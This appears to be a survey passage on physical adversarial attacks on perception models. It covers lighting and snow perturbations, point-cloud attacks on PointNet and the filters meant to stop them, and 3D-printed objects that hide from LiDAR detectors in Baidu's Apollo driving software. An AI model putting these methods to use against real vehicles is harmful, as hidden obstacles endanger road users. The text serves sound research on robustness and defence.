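A lighting attack needs a description of light that a search can adjust. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu and colleagues assume that all light comes from far away, so that the lighting is a brightness for every direction $\omega$ around the object. They write it as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are fixed patterns on a sphere that play the same part as sine waves in the description of a sound:

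$$\ell(\omega)=\sum_{k=1}^{49}U_k\,Y_k(\omega)$$

The first pattern $Y_1$ is equally bright everywhere. The next three are each bright on one side and dark on the other, and later ones alternate more often. The attacker changes the coefficients $U_k$, 147 in total, with one set each for red, green and blue.

Using only 49 patterns excludes light that varies too finely. The most detailed patterns alternate between light and dark six times around a full circle, so no stripe is much narrower than 30 degrees. The attacker therefore can't surround the object with many tiny lamps, the lighting equivalent of pixel noise. Natural light consists mostly of broad gradients, and a matt surface blurs it further. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that patterns up to the second order, nine per colour, reproduce the shading of matt surfaces to within about 1%.

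The restriction rules out some realistic lighting, such as a bare bulb or the sun's disc, but still allows strange tints because the three colours vary separately. Liu and colleagues also tried a stricter skylight model with only three parameters. They still found adversarial lighting, but with more difficulty.

In one simulated example, changing the lighting made ResNet-101 label a T-shirt as a miniskirt. A single lighting condition could also fool the classifier from several angles, including some left out of the search. A matt surface helps the attacker because it looks equally bright from every direction, so the altered shading does not change as the camera moves. The lights that fooled ResNet also fooled networks that the search had not used, succeeding in 81.2% of cases on AlexNet, 78.6% on SqueezeNet, 65.0% on VGG and 43.5% on DenseNet.

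Liu and colleagues photographed real oranges too, using a projector to throw 500 different patterns of light on them. A classifier with about 77% accuracy on its usual test images recognised 4.6% of the photographs. They do not describe these patterns as optimised against the classifier, so the failure looks like a general weakness under unusual light. (The photographs were a test for networks trained on rendered images, which did better.)

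### Shadows and projected light

Attackers can also light only part of an object. *When Lighting Deceives* lists earlier attacks that used projected patterns, laser beams, reflected light and shadows, mostly against classifiers of traffic signs and faces. These attacks leave no mark on the object and end when the attacker removes the light source or the card that casts the shadow.

Light-based attacks depend heavily on the surrounding light, which can overwhelm the attacker's. A projector that adds 200 lux to a sign brightens it by half in a room lit at 400 lux, but by only 1% in daylight of 20,000 lux. Liu and colleagues count shadows among the attacks that work less well in bright surroundings, but that should depend on the kind of light. A shadow removes direct light, so it is darkest relative to its surroundings under a strong sun and nearly vanishes under an overcast sky. Liu and colleagues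 also mention later attacks with reflected and natural light that hold up better in strong ambient light.

Many simulated lighting attacks treat each part of the picture as either lit or unlit, which leaves visible edges. *When Lighting Deceives* instead uses soft spots of light that fade with distance from the centre.

### Snow that misleads motion estimates

Weather adds many small moving objects to a scene. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) studies its effect on optical flow, the estimate of how far each pixel's content moves between two video frames. The paper places 3,000 simulated snowflakes in the 3D space of scenes from Sintel, an animated film that researchers use as a test set. The flakes disappear behind objects, look smaller in the distance and fall consistently from frame to frame.

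The attack adjusts each flake's position, brightness and transparency so that the network estimates no motion, and a penalty keeps the flakes near their original paths. The table shows how many pixels the estimated motion shifts from the estimate on the clean frames. The last column is PCFA, a strong pixel attack.

| Method | Random snow | Optimised snow | Pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
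| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer, the most accurate methods on clean video, are the most vulnerable to the pixel attack but resist snow better than FlowNet2 and FlowNetCRobust. Schmalfuss and colleagues explain that the accurate methods pick out single flakes, while the others spread a flake's motion over the area around it. Robustness to pixel noise is therefore a poor guide to robustness in bad weather. The measure is slightly unfair to the accurate methods, because it penalizes any change from a network's estimate on the clean frames, even when the network correctly reports a flake's movement.

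Optimising the snowflakes roughly doubled their effect on the accurate methods, but adding more random flakes had nearly as much effect. RAFT's estimate shifted by 9.81 pixels with 5,000 random flakes, compared with 10.32 pixels with 3,000 optimised ones. FlowNet2's estimate shifted by 23.42 pixels with the 5,000 random flakes, far more than with the optimised ones. Optimised rain and sparks were about as harmful as snow, while optimised fog had little effect.

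### Attack or ordinary distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when a model receives inputs unlike its training data. A network that has mostly seen upright buses will do badly on overturned ones even without an attacker. Critics can therefore argue that odd poses and dim light reveal a gap in the training data and should not count as attacks. Alcorn and colleagues largely agree. They call their poses out-of-distribution, suggest that ImageNet reflects its photographers' habits, and describe classifying objects in arbitrary poses as "ill-posed". Their 97% figure came from random sampling, without a search. The random viewpoints in ViewFool, the oranges and the random snow support the same argument, since they all caused many errors without an optimiser.

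*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) argues that ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unusual positions, cannot measure the worst case, which an attacker looks for. Dong and colleagues say the same, and their figures support it. Random viewpoints raised ResNet-50's error rate from 19% to 54%, and their search for adversarial viewpoints raised it to 89%. In the lighting experiments, optimised changes were also more effective than random ones of the same maximum size.

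Errors caused by small changes are even harder to explain as distribution shift. Madan and colleagues searched for errors within the range of scenes that their networks had trained on, so no viewpoint was unfamiliar. Small camera movements were often enough to cause an error. This is better evidence than the 8-degree rotations in *Strike (with) a Pose*, which started from random poses. However, the networks already made many mistakes before the search, so every scene was close to one that caused an error.

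Both sides are right about different experiments. Unfamiliar data probably explains most of the 97%, while the gap between random and optimised viewpoints measures what a search adds. Whether the result is also an attack depends on who can control the parameter. An attacker can tilt a road sign or aim a lamp at it but can't control where snowflakes fall, and Schmalfuss and colleagues say their method is a worst-case test, not a real-world threat. Attackers have partial control over viewpoint, because they can't choose the path of a car's camera but can turn the object so that the camera sees it at a bad angle. The spread in ViewFool's distribution matters here because a car passes through any single viewpoint in an instant.

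### Newer models

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, tested people and models on rendered images of 51 objects, both upright and rotated. Each question offered the correct label and one wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time scored 98.9%. The best of five vision networks scored 70.1%, though all five were nearly perfect on upright objects. Among vision-language models, versions of GPT-4 and Claude also did much worse on rotated objects, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%.

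Nearly half of the rotated images were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified, which could bias the test against networks. On the remaining rotated images, people were still almost perfect and the best vision network scored 82%. However, when people saw each image for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their scores fell towards those of the networks. EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random rotations, compared with 97% for Inception-v3 in 2018. Part of that improvement comes from an easier test, which used only objects that EfficientNet recognised when upright and varied only their rotation.

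Measurements from 2025 and 2026, on different tasks, show smaller but persistent losses. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tested how well vision transformers mark out objects from unseen camera angles. The DINO family, which learns from images without labels, did best, but every model got worse as the view changed. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) asked vision-language models to judge from a picture how far a task had progressed, given a demonstration filmed from the same angle or a different one. Changing the angle raised the error score from 14.6 to 20.5 for GPT-5, from 16.8 to 30.9 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and only from 19.8 to 21.1 for GPT-5-mini.

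Robot policies also still have trouble when the camera moves. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) and *G3VLA* (2026) both test vision-language-action models from camera angles absent from training and report that their designs beat ordinary ones. One remedy is to train on many viewpoints, but *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) warns that collecting enough images of unusual poses is impractical. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) train on the viewpoints that cause errors.

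*When Lighting Deceives* is the main recent evidence on lighting. Its optimised light impaired versions of CLIP and three models that answer questions about images in words (LLaVA-1.6, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP). Those attacks are simulated, whereas *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) studies lighting that an attacker could set up physically. The older failures therefore persist, though much less in some models than in others. Gemini's result suggests that a large model can handle unusual poses, but it comes from a fixed set of images. No published search for the worst viewpoint or light seems to cover the strongest models of 2026.

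## Adversarial point clouds

Attackers move, add or remove points in a point cloud to make a network misclassify the object it represents. Much of this research targets PointNet, a classifier from 2016 whose design explains why changing a few points is often enough to fool it.

### How PointNet turns points into a class

Because a point cloud has no order, shuffling the points must not change the answer. *PointNet++* (2017), which extends the network to look at local neighbourhoods, sums up the original design in one formula:

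$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\gamma\Big(\max_{i=1,\dots,n} h(x_i)\Big)$$

The small network $h$ turns the coordinates of each point into a list of numbers, called features. PointNet then keeps the largest value of each feature across all the points, a step known as max pooling, and a second network $\gamma$ turns these maxima into class scores. A maximum is the same in any order, so the order of the points doesn't matter. (The full network also applies learned transformations to the points and their features before this step.)

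Suppose a cloud has three points, and $h$ returns the features (5, 1) for point A, (2, 4) for B and (3, 3) for C. The maxima are 5, from A, and 4, from B. Deleting C doesn't change the output, because $\gamma$ still receives (5, 4). *PointNet* (2016) named the points that supply a maximum, like A and B, "critical points". In real objects, they trace a rough skeleton of the shape.

The original paper presents this as a strength, since a sensor can miss many non-critical points without affecting the result. Extra points have no effect either, as long as none of their features exceeds the current maximum. But a single new point with features (6, 0) would change what $\gamma$ receives, however many ordinary points surround it, because the maximum keeps the new value in full, whereas an average over 1,000 points would dilute it.

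### Shifting and adding points

Xiang and colleagues chose PointNet as their victim model partly because earlier tests had found it robust. All their attacks are white-box and targeted. For an original cloud $x$ and a target class $t$, they look for an altered cloud $x'$ that minimises

$$\max\Big(0,\ \max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x')-Z_t(x')\Big)+\lambda\,D(x,x')$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$ and $D$ measures the size of the change. If the target class scores 3 and the best other class scores 5, the first term is 2. It reaches zero when the target catches up, and from then on the search only makes the change smaller. The researchers set $\lambda$ by a ten-step binary search and kept the smallest change that worked.

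When the attack shifts existing points, each altered point has a known original, so $D$ can be the Euclidean length of all the shifts together. Adding points is harder, because a new point could go anywhere and has no original to compare it with. Xiang and colleagues solve the placement problem with a procedure they call initialise-and-shift. They place the new points on top of the object's critical points, then move them by gradient steps on the objective. A copy of an existing point doesn't alter any maximum, so the search starts from the unaltered classification. Afterwards they discard the new points that have barely moved.

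To measure the change, they compare every point $y$ in the adversarial set $S'$ with the nearest point $x$ in the original set $S$. The Hausdorff measure takes the worst case and the Chamfer measure takes the average:

$$D_H=\max_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|^2,\qquad D_C=\frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{y\in S'}\min_{x\in S}\|x-y\|^2$$

Suppose the original points are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the attacker adds (0, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0.3, 0). The new points lie 0.1 and 0.3 from their nearest originals, so the squared distances are 0.01 and 0.09. The Hausdorff measure is the larger of these, 0.09, and the Chamfer measure is their average, 0.05. If $S'$ also includes the two original points, which have zero distance, the Chamfer measure halves to 0.025, so comparing published values requires knowing which points were averaged. Both measures are one-sided. The reverse comparison, from each original to its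 nearest point in the adversarial cloud, would always give zero because the originals are still there.

The two measures lead to different attacks. If 49 of 50 added points stay on the surface and one moves 0.5 away, the Chamfer measure is only 0.005, while the Hausdorff measure is 0.25. An attack constrained by the Chamfer measure can therefore place a few points far from the surface. The Hausdorff measure depends only on the farthest point, so an attack constrained by it can move all the others nearly as far without increasing the measure.

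The tests used ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-drawn objects in 40 categories. Xiang and colleagues sampled 1,024 points from each object's surface and scaled them to fit a ball of radius 1. They took 25 objects from each of the ten largest categories and tried to get each object misclassified as each of the other nine, making 2,250 attacks. Shifting points succeeded every time, as did adding scattered points under either measure. The average shift had a total length of 0.30, or less than 0.01 per point if all of them moved equally. The Hausdorff version added 88 points on average, and the Chamfer version added 51, with more obvious outliers.

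### Clusters and small objects

Scattered points close to a surface are hard to produce in the real world, so Xiang and colleagues also tried adding one to three compact clusters of points. To choose the starting positions, they collected the 32 most important critical points from each of eight objects in the target class. They then used a clustering program to group nearby points and drop isolated ones, and started from the largest groups, with 32 points each. For example, to make PointNet classify an object as a chair, the attack first adds points where chairs tend to have critical ones. The search then moves the points while penalizing each cluster's width and its distance from the object.

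In one variant, each added group is a miniature aeroplane of 64 points, which the search may deform only slightly. Xiang and colleagues imagined an attacker who keeps small drones hovering around the object. The table shows how often PointNet output the target class.

| Number added | Clusters | Small aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 97.3% |

Single clusters averaged 0.54 across, more than a quarter of the ball's diameter, while clusters in groups of three averaged 0.18.

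The altered clouds rarely worked on other networks. Targeted attacks hardly transferred, and untargeted success rates ranged from 1.9% to 48.3%, as the next table shows. DGCNN is a network that combines features from neighbouring points.

| Attack | PointNet++ | DGCNN | PointNet trained on more varied data | PointNet with other starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted points | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.5% |
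| Scattered points (Hausdorff) | 8.9% | 6.8% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Scattered points (Chamfer) | 3.6% | 7.4% | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Three clusters | 8.9% | 16.9% | 46.5% | 48.3% |
| Three aeroplanes | 9.6% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 39.2% |

Shifted and scattered points failed even against a second PointNet with the same design, so they must depend on details of the first network's weights. Clusters worked much better against the second network, probably because they start from features that belong to the target class, which any PointNet is likely to have learned.

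Xiang and colleagues suggest that PointNet's structure could also protect image classifiers. They computed fast-gradient noise against LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, and turned the noisy digits into point clouds for PointNet. At a noise level of 0.3, LeNet classified 18.7% of the images correctly and PointNet 96.8%. But LeNet's accuracy rose to 86.2% when the researchers first converted each image to pure black and white, a step that PointNet's input also required, so most of the gain comes from that conversion. The researchers also did not optimise the noise against PointNet, so the test measures only how well an attack on LeNet transfers to it.

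### Fewer points, or missing ones

The shifting attack moves nearly every point in the cloud. Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, asked how few are enough. They give every point $p_i$ a switch $a_i$ and a displacement $e_i$, so that the new position is $p_i+a_ie_i$, and minimise

$$\lambda_1\|a\|_1+\lambda_2 D(P,P')+h(P')$$

Here $P$ and $P'$ are the original and altered clouds, and $h$ is positive while the network still predicts the correct class. The number of switched-on points has no useful gradient, so the search lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1 and penalises the sum. At the end, every point with a nonzero switch counts as moved.

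This untargeted attack fooled PointNet on 89.38% of ModelNet40 objects while moving an average of 36 points out of 1,024. An untargeted version of Xiang and colleagues' attack moved 967 points and succeeded in 85.9% of cases. Although the search started from a random selection, about half of the points it chose were critical points, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. On ScanObjectNN, a set of objects from real indoor scans, the attack had a success rate of 91.72% and moved 34 points. Against DGCNN, it moved 107 points and succeeded on only 62.16% of the ModelNet40 objects, probably because DGCNN relies less on isolated points than PointNet does.

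Attackers can also delete points, though Xiang and colleagues ruled this out so that the points would still cover the whole surface. Kim and colleagues describe two deletion attacks. Wicker and Kwiatkowska repeatedly removed critical points until the classifier failed, and Zheng and colleagues removed the points with the most influence on the loss.

In PointNet's formula, removing a point can only lower the maxima, adding one can only raise them, and shifting one can do either. Removal should therefore be the weaker attack, and later measurements mostly support this. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models* (2025) tested an undefended model that classified 70.99% of clean ModelNet40 objects correctly. Removing 200 points reduced its accuracy to 53.04%, while two attacks that added points and several that shifted them reduced it to almost zero. Two other shifting attacks,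 PGD and KNN, only reduced it to 63.82% and 51.86%.

### Generated point clouds

Other attacks train a generative network to produce adversarial clouds, which avoids a separate search for each object. *Generating Unrestricted 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes two early examples. AdvPC passes its perturbations through an autoencoder, a network that compresses a shape and rebuilds it, so that they transfer better to other models. LG-GAN takes a clean cloud and a target label and returns an altered cloud.

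Dai and colleagues start from random noise instead of an existing object. They first train a generator to make realistic chairs, cars or aeroplanes, then train it further to make ones that the victim model misclassifies. Distance measures don't apply because there is no original to compare with. They call these examples unrestricted, and define them as any point clouds whose true class differs from the victim model's prediction. During training, they use a second classifier's prediction in place of the true class, so an example counts as a chair if that classifier labels it as one.

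For chairs, the attack succeeded on PointNet in 94.34% of cases. Chairs made to fool PointNet also fooled PointNet++ in 99.98% of cases and DGCNN in 60.49%, far above the transfer rates for shifted points. However, the PointNet++ figure almost entirely reflects a failure on unfamiliar input rather than the effect of the attack. Dai and colleagues found that PointNet++ misclassified about 99.9% of the generated objects before any adversarial training, perhaps because their fine detail differs from that of real data.

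The most recent method of this kind uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a shape by removing a little noise at a time. In *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compress a cloud from a different class into a short code and use that code to guide the denoising of the clean cloud, so the object gradually takes on features of the other class. They limit each step with a version of the Chamfer distance that also accounts for point density. The black-box attack fooled PointNet++, CurveNet and PointConv in 86% to 87% of cases.

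That rate is less impressive because Zhao and colleagues count every misclassified cloud as a success, including any that the model would have misclassified without the attack, and because their changes are large. They report a Hausdorff distance of 0.074, which by their formula is a squared distance, so the farthest point lies about 0.27 from the original surface points in a cube with sides of length 1. Larger changes generally transfer more easily between models. In the same comparison, an iterative gradient attack computed on PointNet fooled PointNet++ in 78.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for the tiny shifts of Xiang and colleagues. If an aeroplane takes on enough of a chair's features, a person might also hesitate over its class, and we can't tell from distances alone whether they would.

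### From edited points to a real surface

Almost all of these attacks edit recorded coordinates, so they are not scene attacks. This is also true of recent work. *Topo-ADV* (2026), for example, changes a cloud's topology (its holes and how its parts connect) by moving recorded points.

Some of the edits have rough physical counterparts. Another object in front of the sensor removes points, though in whole patches and not one at a time. A real object beside the target adds a cluster, as in the drone scenario. ModelNet40 is still an easy setting for the attacker, because its clouds cover each object evenly from all sides. A LiDAR records only the surfaces that face it, at the spots where its beams land, so the attacker can't choose which points of a new object appear in the scan. Attackers can also aim false laser returns at the sensor, and Wen, Lin and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Geometry-Aware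 Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* that an adversarial cloud could serve as a plan for doing this.

Shifted points are the most ambiguous case. Wen and colleagues point out that a shifted cloud may describe a deformed surface, the original surface sampled at different spots, or a mixture of the two. An attacker could build only the deformed surface. If a sensor scanned the original surface again, it would sample different spots, and the attack would disappear.

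Their basic attack, GeoA3, tries to keep the altered cloud looking like a smooth surface. People judge a point cloud mainly by its outline, because it has no texture or shading, so stray points stand out. Besides Chamfer and Hausdorff distances, the objective includes a penalty on changes in curvature. For a point $p$ with surface normal $n_p$ and a set $N_p$ of its 16 nearest neighbours, they estimate the curvature as

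$$\kappa(p)=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{q\in N_p}\left|\left\langle\frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|},\,n_p\right\rangle\right|$$

On a flat surface, all neighbours lie at right angles to the normal and $\kappa$ is zero. If an attack lifts one point off the surface by the distance to its neighbours, each neighbour then lies at 45 degrees to the normal and $\kappa$ rises to 0.71. The penalty is the squared difference from the original curvature, averaged over all points, so it suppresses spikes but allows a gentle bulge. In an online study, 128 participants compared GeoA3's results with those of Xiang and colleagues' attack and found GeoA3's closer to the original in 82.06% of 1,500 trials.

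For attacks that should survive a new scan, Wen and colleagues add another penalty that keeps the points evenly spread, so bunching them doesn't help the search. After every update, they also project each point's displacement onto the surface normal. This removes sideways movement, which would only sample the same surface elsewhere.

They then tested whether the surface itself was adversarial. A reconstruction program turned each altered cloud of 10,000 points into a closed mesh, and they sampled a new cloud from that mesh. The attack still worked in 19.65% of cases on PointNet, 11.20% on PointNet++ and 8.24% on DGCNN. An earlier method by Tsai and colleagues with the same goal succeeded in 14.78%, 6.24% and 4.17%. Most of the effect therefore depended on the exact choice of points, even in attacks designed to bend the surface.

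Finally, Wen and colleagues 3D-printed 15 of the meshes in resin and scanned the prints. PointNet misclassified 11 of the 15 scans. This tested the attack on physical objects, but they had chosen all 15 from those that had already survived the simulated test. If the 15 were typical of that group, about 14% of the original attacks on PointNet would survive both rebuilding and printing (11/15 of 19.65%). Printing and scanning unaltered copies, as Athalye and colleagues did with their turtle and baseball, would show how many of the 11 errors come from the printing and scanning. A scan of a single printed object is also much more complete than the few returns a car's LiDAR gets from a distant object.

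### Filters and attacks that get past them

The simplest defence removes stray points before classification. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) calculates each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and deletes points whose average is unusually large. Wen and colleagues used it to delete a fixed share of points from each of a set of clouds, all of which had fooled PointNet. The table shows how many attacks still succeeded.

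| Attack | No filter | 1% removed | 5% removed | 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, shifted points | 100% | 1.42% | 0.98% | 0.49% |
| Tsai and colleagues | 100% | 23.84% | 14.50% | 8.12% |
| GeoA3 | 100% | 83.47% | 52.61% | 11.71% |

Deleting ten outlying points, about 1 per cent of the 1,024, stopped nearly every attack that shifted points. This shows that the attacks' perfect success rate depended on those few outliers, even though the search could move every point.

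GeoA3 survives point removal better because its penalties prevent those outliers. Without the Hausdorff term, its success after 1% of points were removed fell from 83.47% to 24.51%, and without the curvature term it fell to 53.85%. GeoA3 also uses a different loss function. Xiang and colleagues' loss stops increasing the target class's score once it ties for the highest, so a small disturbance can undo the attack. GeoA3's loss keeps raising the target's probability, which leaves a margin. With the older loss, GeoA3's success after 20% removal was 4.44% instead of 11.71%.

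Other defences resample the cloud. Simple random sampling (SRS) deletes points at random. According to *Beyond Defenses* (2026), DUP-Net removes outliers and then uses a trained network to fill the cloud back up to its original size. Wen and colleagues tested their attack by rebuilding a surface from the cloud and sampling it again. This stopped more than 80% of attacks made to withstand it, so it would be a stronger defence than SRS or DUP-Net, but it requires a fairly complete cloud, which a moving car rarely has.

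Studies report different results for the same filter. After outlier removal, the shifting attack on PointNet succeeded in 0.31% of cases in Dai and colleagues' tests on chairs, about 1% in Wen and colleagues' tests and 13.82% in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The studies used different data and filter settings, and Zhao and colleagues' broader definition of success probably raises their figure. Neither kind of filter stops many removal attacks on PointNet, because these attacks leave no stray points to find. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, deleting the 400 most critical points succeeded in 59.64% of cases without a filter and 56.28% with outlier removal.

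Many newer attacks avoid creating outliers. *PWAVEP* (2026) traces the change from early gradient attacks, which left points hanging off the surface, to methods that preserve the shape or hide their changes where the surface is already complicated. The diffusion attack on PointNet++ succeeded 84.7% of the time after outlier removal, compared with 86.0% before. *3D-ANC* (2025) measured DGCNN's accuracy under a shape-preserving attack at 2.5% without a defence, 6.2% with outlier removal, 8.1% with DUP-Net and 13.5% with a diffusion model that cleans the cloud. Accuracy reached 41.9% with PointCutMix, which trains on clouds spliced together from two objects, and 28.4% with the paper's own method. It was only 3.7% with ordinary adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples.

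An attacker who knows about a filter can include it in the search for an adversarial cloud. Random sampling is the easiest to include, because the attacker can average the loss over many random subsets, as EOT averages over camera views. Outlier removal deletes points outright, but the attacker can apply it in each round and compute gradients for the points that remain. A defence tested only on adversarial clouds made without accounting for it may therefore look stronger than it is.

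Several recent defences learn to repair or tolerate altered clouds. *APC* (2026) trains a small module on pairs of clean and attacked clouds to shift every point of an incoming cloud and cancel the attack. The paper reports that the module also works on types of attack absent from training. *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation* trains short extra inputs, called prompts, for an existing model. Averaged over eight attacks, the model's accuracy rose from 21.10% to 72.58%. Accuracy on clean objects also rose, from 70.99% to 90.52%, so part of the improvement comes from a better classifier. The defence was weakest against AdvPC, with 39.99% accuracy.

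## Attacks on LiDAR and sensor fusion

To fool a car's LiDAR without editing its recorded points, an attacker must either build an object whose reflections produce a misleading point cloud or interfere with the reflections before they reach the sensor.

### How a scan becomes a set of boxes

A LiDAR sends out its pulses in a fixed set of directions. Light travels to the surface and back, so an echo that arrives after time $\tau_i$ comes from a distance of $c\tau_i/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Each beam has a known direction $\mathbf{r}_i$, which gives the position of the point:

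$$\mathbf{p}_i=\frac{c\,\tau_i}{2}\,\mathbf{r}_i$$

The sensor also records the intensity of each echo.

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes the next steps in version 2.0 of Apollo, Baidu's driving platform. The software uses a detailed map to discard points outside the area of interest. It then divides the ground into a grid and groups the remaining points by the cell they lie above. For each cell, it calculates eight numbers, including the number of points, their mean and maximum height, and mean intensity. A network uses these numbers to estimate whether each cell belongs to an obstacle, how confident the detection is, what kind of obstacle it is and where its centre lies.

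Apollo links cells with an obstacle probability above 0.5 into clusters. It keeps a cluster if the average confidence is above 0.1 and the cluster contains more than three points, then fits a box around its points. A tracker combines the boxes from successive scans. An attacker can therefore hide an object without removing its points by making the network's output low enough for the few cells the object occupies.

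The LiDAR's scanning pattern limits which point clouds an attacker can produce. An attacker who edits a recorded scan can change all three coordinates of any point, but one who reshapes an object can only move each point along its beam. Neighbouring beams often hit the same triangle of the object's mesh, so moving one vertex changes several distances together. Any beam that the object blocks also no longer returns a point from the background.

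The simulated sensor in this study has about 2,000 horizontal beam directions. If they cover a full circle, they are 0.18 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 3 cm at 10 metres and 13 cm at 40 metres. A narrow dent may fall between two beams, and the beams hit different spots as the car moves. Paint is little help to the attacker because it hardly affects the light's travel time, though it can change the intensity of the echo.

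### LiDAR-Adv

Cao and colleagues designed LiDAR-Adv, an attack that changes an object's shape until Apollo no longer detects it. They took the beam directions from a real scan of a road and calculated where each beam would first hit the object. They then deleted the points behind the object, which gave them a real scan with one simulated object in it.

The distance along a beam usually changes smoothly as a vertex moves, but the number of points Apollo sorts into each cell does not. A point counts fully in one cell until it crosses the border, so a small movement normally leaves the counts unchanged and the gradient is zero. During the search, LiDAR-Adv replaces this sorting with a soft version that splits each point between neighbouring cells. Suppose cells are 1 unit wide, and a point lies 0.3 from the centre of its own cell and 0.7 from the centre of the next. If the weight is 1 minus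 the distance, the point counts as 0.7 in its own cell and 0.3 in the next. Moving it slightly now changes both counts, so the gradient is no longer zero. In three dimensions, the attack multiplies the weights for the three axes.

These blurred counts differ from the ones Apollo calculates, and an object that fools the soft version may not fool the real one. Cao and colleagues therefore switched to a steeper function. The follow-up paper *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives a form that, for cells of width 1 and a distance $d$ from the cell's centre, amounts to

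$$w(d)=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\tanh\!\big(\mu(d-\tfrac12)\big)$$

With $\mu=20$, the point in the example counts as 0.9997 in its own cell and 0.0003 in the next. These values are almost exact, but the function is so flat away from the border that the gradient nearly vanishes again. As a compromise, LiDAR-Adv blends a steep function with a gentler one.

The search lowers the network's confidence in the area of the object. It also penalises uneven movement of neighbouring vertices, as MeshAdv does, and large movement of any vertex. Cao and colleagues started with cubes of two sizes and tested each in 45 combinations of position and orientation. They also tried an evolutionary search. The table shows how often Apollo failed to detect the simulated object.

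| Search | 50 cm cube | 75 cm cube |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients (white-box) | 32 of 45 (71%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |
| Evolutionary (black-box) | 28 of 45 (62%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |

The larger cube was harder to hide, probably because more beams hit it. Using gradients helped less than one might expect, but it also produced smoother objects, which are easier to print. A single object optimised for nine positions, 50 cm apart on a grid, went undetected in all nine. In a separate test, attempts to make the network give the object a chosen wrong label, such as "pedestrian", succeeded in 75% of cases.

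In a physical test, the researchers 3D-printed one of the objects at full size, placed it on a road and drove past with a LiDAR on the car. Apollo missed it in all 36 scans taken around the target position. However, it also missed an ordinary box of the same size in 6 of 18 scans, so it did not detect such boxes reliably even without an attack. A similar experiment in the follow-up paper had a stronger baseline. A later version of Apollo's LiDAR model detected an ordinary 75 cm box in 84 of 99 scans and the adversarial one in only 1 of 108. Successive scans from one drive are very similar, so these counts represent far fewer independent trials.

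### An object on the roof

Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) point out in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* that LiDAR-Adv fits its objects to a few particular scans. They instead wanted one object that would hide any car carrying it on its roof. They searched for it using 6,864 cars from KITTI, a public collection of driving scans, and evaluated it on 6,544 others. They fitted a 3D car model to the points of each car to find its roof, then added the object to the scan by simulated ray casting.

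The search started with a sphere of 162 vertices and allowed none of them to move more than 70 cm sideways or 50 cm vertically from the centre. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for one car, so the attack has to suppress them all. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=-\sum_{(y,s)}\mathrm{IoU}(y^*,y)\,\log(1-s)$$

Here $y^*$ is the car's true box, $y$ a proposed box and $s$ the detector's confidence in it. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A proposal with an IoU of 0.8 adds 1.84 to the loss at a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.08 at a confidence of 0.1. The sum leaves out proposals whose confidence or IoU is below 0.1.

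Tu and colleagues attacked detectors that represent LiDAR points differently. PIXOR divides space into small blocks and records which ones contain points. PointPillar groups the points into vertical columns and applies a PointNet to each. PointRCNN works on the raw points. The table shows how often each detector missed a car with the object present after finding it without the object.

| Object optimised against | PIXOR | PointPillar | PointRCNN |
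|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 8.2% | 20.1% |
| PointPillar | 54.9% | 57.5% | 28.4% |
| PointRCNN | 33.3% | 20.5% | 32.3% |

A variant of PIXOR that records the density of points was the easiest to fool, with an attack success rate of 80.9%. The researchers suggest that PointRCNN resists best because every point can propose a box, and a nearby car has too many points for the attack to suppress all the proposals. PointRCNN failed mostly on distant cars, and the attack almost never worked close to the sensor. To test whether the input representation matters, they gave PIXOR the column-based input of PointPillar without changing the rest of the network, and PIXOR became much more robust.

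The shape also transferred fairly well between networks of the same design. Objects made for one PIXOR hid 54% or 74% of cars from another with different starting weights, depending on which of the two the object was made for. The shifted points of Xiang and colleagues rarely fooled a second PointNet. The tasks differ, but a shape that has to work on thousands of cars probably depends less on the details of one network.

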